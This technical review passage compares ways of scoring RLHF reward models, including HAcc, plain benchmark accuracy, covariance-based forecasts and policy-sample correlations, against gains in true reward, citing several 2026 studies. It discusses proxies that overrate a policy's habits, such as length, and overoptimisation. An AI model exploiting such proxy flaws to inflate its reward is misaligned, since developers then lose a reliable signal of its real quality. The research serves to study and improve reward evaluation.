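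HAcc made almost no difference for Qwen. It equalled plain accuracy for 10 of the 13 reward models and forgave at most 2 examples out of 500 for the others. This Qwen model had no instruction training, so its own answers probably scored so low that almost every test answer was above their average. For the larger Llama, HAcc forgave nearly half of all mistakes.

### Other prompts and other judges

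Plain accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the increase in true reward less well than accuracy on the training prompts did, even after Shang and colleagues relabelled the benchmark's answers with ArmoRM. The correlations between benchmark accuracy and the increase in true reward were −0.24 and −0.40 for the Llama models, 0.18 for Qwen and −0.89 for OLMo. The last is unlikely to be due to chance. The reward model with the highest benchmark accuracy improved OLMo slightly less than any of the other 12 did.

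Two variations of the experiment also used the smaller Llama. With prompts from another dataset, WildChat, both correlations were negative, at about −0.27 for plain accuracy and −0.15 for HAcc. With a Skywork reward model as the true reward instead of ArmoRM, they rose to 0.76 and 0.89. But five of the 13 proxies in that test were also Skywork models. Those five had the highest HAcc and produced the five largest increases, so much of the correlation may reflect their similarity to the true reward model. The result still shows that the ceiling of 0.4 in the main experiment is not a property of the measure.

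When a GPT model compared the larger Llama's answers before and after training, neither measure really correlated with the results. The reward model with the lowest plain accuracy, RM-Gemma-2B, produced the highest win rate, 77%.

### Mistakes the score still misses

HAcc removes penalties from plain accuracy and adds none, so it also gives 100% to the proxy that stalls training by giving a worthless answer a reward of 0.8. This error is harmful according to the theory behind HAcc, but HAcc uses only the part of the theory that gives reasons for not penalizing errors.

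More worryingly, a reward model can raise its HAcc by overrating the policy's own answers. If it gives high scores to some habit of the policy, such as excessive length, the average score of the policy's answers may exceed the score of every rejected answer in the test set. HAcc is then 100% however badly the model ranks the test answers. This leniency is right when the policy already writes better answers than those in the test set, because it has little to learn from their order. But HAcc can be just as high when the reward model merely overrates the policy's answers.

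The reward model that did worst in the experiment, internlm2-1.8b, had an HAcc of 85%, higher than four of the other 12. Training the smaller Llama with it lowered the Llama's true reward by 1.95, and a GPT judge preferred the resulting model's answers to the original's in only 0.9% of comparisons. Each of the other 12 reward models raised the true reward by between 0.35 and 0.46.

HAcc also can't give a proxy credit for an error. The true reward always scores 100%, so L can at best tie with it, and a developer who ranked the two by HAcc would see no reason to choose L. Shang and colleagues suspect that rankings contain too little information about the true reward, which would limit any measure based on rankings alone.

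### A separate score for every policy

Plain accuracy gives each reward model the same score whichever policy a developer plans to train, so it can't rank the reward models correctly for all four language models. Internlm2 was the best of the 13 reward models for OLMo and the worst for the other three. HAcc ranks it fourth for OLMo and between sixth and eighth for the others, which is an adjustment in the right direction but much too small.

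This adjustment gives up the portability that EPIC was built for, because an HAcc score applies only to one starting policy. The Skywork reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B, for example, has an HAcc of 92% for the larger Llama and 83% for OLMo, and drops from fourth place to ninth. Anyone who publishes a reward model would have to leave the scoring to its users. This is a small inconvenience for a developer with one policy to train, but a public leaderboard would need a separate column for every policy.

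A score measured at the start of training can also become outdated, because the policy may later produce kinds of answers that the test set doesn't contain.

### Scoring proxies on the policy's own answers

No independent replication of HAcc seems to have appeared yet. Several other papers from 2026 find that accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicts how well training will go, and some propose alternatives that use answers from the policy.

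*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models that reason before giving a verdict with ones that answer immediately. The reasoning models did better on the fixed test, but policies trained with the non-reasoning models usually reached and kept higher quality. The exception was the smallest policy, which did better with a reasoning model. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that retraining a reward model on checked outputs from the policy made it better at choosing captions but worse on the benchmark. It advises developers to test how well a reward model picks the best of their own policy's samples.

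Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, measure a proxy's quality by the correlation between its advantages and an expert's, calculated from 16 answers per prompt. In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert. When the proxy was a model with a written grading guide, guides with a higher initial correlation usually led to better stories. But proxies that relied on graded examples could be overoptimised sooner despite a high correlation. Ye and Benton therefore call the correlation a useful heuristic and measure it again as the policy changes.

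Correlation would not pick out L, however. Under the starting policy, L's correlation with the true reward is 0.25 and S's is 0.998.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tracks a reward during training on problems with an answer key. The reward is a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Across 25,600 samples from the changing policy, the estimates differed from the actual success rate by 0.074 on average, and this gap did not grow during training. The average gap for a more ordinary judge was 0.141. Only some of the improvement in the reward carried over to the policy, because for some groups of answers neither reward gave the policy much to learn from.

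### Forecasting the effect of a new reward

A developer often wants to know whether replacing one reward model with another will help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, sample answers from the current policy, score them with both reward models, and compute

$$\mathbb E_x\bigl[\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\bigl(f(x,y),\ \hat R_{\text{new}}(x,y)-\hat R_{\text{old}}(x,y)\bigr)\bigr]$$

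Here $f$ can be any property of an answer, such as its length or its true reward. If the covariance is positive, answers with more of that property gain reward from the change, and training should produce more of it. The forecast is a first-order approximation, so it should be most accurate near the start of training.

Wang and colleagues tested this on a small Qwen model, with stronger reward models supplying the true reward. They made eight altered proxies by retraining the original to reward or penalize features such as headers and lists, and fixed their forecasts before training any policy. They left two of the proxies out of the main analysis because training on them lengthened answers until many hit the length limit. For the other six, the forecasts ranked the changes in true reward almost correctly after 20 to 30 steps, with a rank correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the gap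 between proxy and true reward.

By steps 160 to 200, the correlation for the gap had fallen to −0.77. The observed order had reversed, so a short trial run would have been just as misleading. The reversal also appeared with GRPO, but not when Wang and colleagues switched to three reward models trained on more data or a different base model. They then applied the method to 13 older modifications whose results they already knew. It ranked the effects on the gap very well, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.99, but ranked the effects on true reward much less well, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.51.

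Replacing the true reward with L shows how such a reversal can happen. The covariance between the true reward and the change is −0.63, which predicts that true reward will suffer. It does at first, but by time 30 the policy trained on L has the higher true reward.

Using L's actual effect on the first step can't fix this, because the benefit comes later, when the other policy stalls. More generally, if a proxy and the true reward have the same variance under the policy, their covariance can't exceed the true reward's variance. A measure based on this covariance can rate a proxy higher for spreading the rewards further apart, but not for steering the policy away from a point where it would stall.

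Methods that predict the result of optimisation have the opposite weakness, because they describe where training should end and wouldn't show whether it stalls before then. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) starts from models that developers have already trained on other rewards. If a new reward is a weighted sum of those rewards, developers can derive its optimal policy by combining the existing policies' log-probabilities. They could then evaluate this predicted policy with the true reward before paying for a training run. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) similarly derives a formula for how much true reward is lost when a model is aligned to a proxy instead.

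Russo's ratio for success conditioning does credit L, but it covers a single round of imitation, and computing it requires the true success probabilities.
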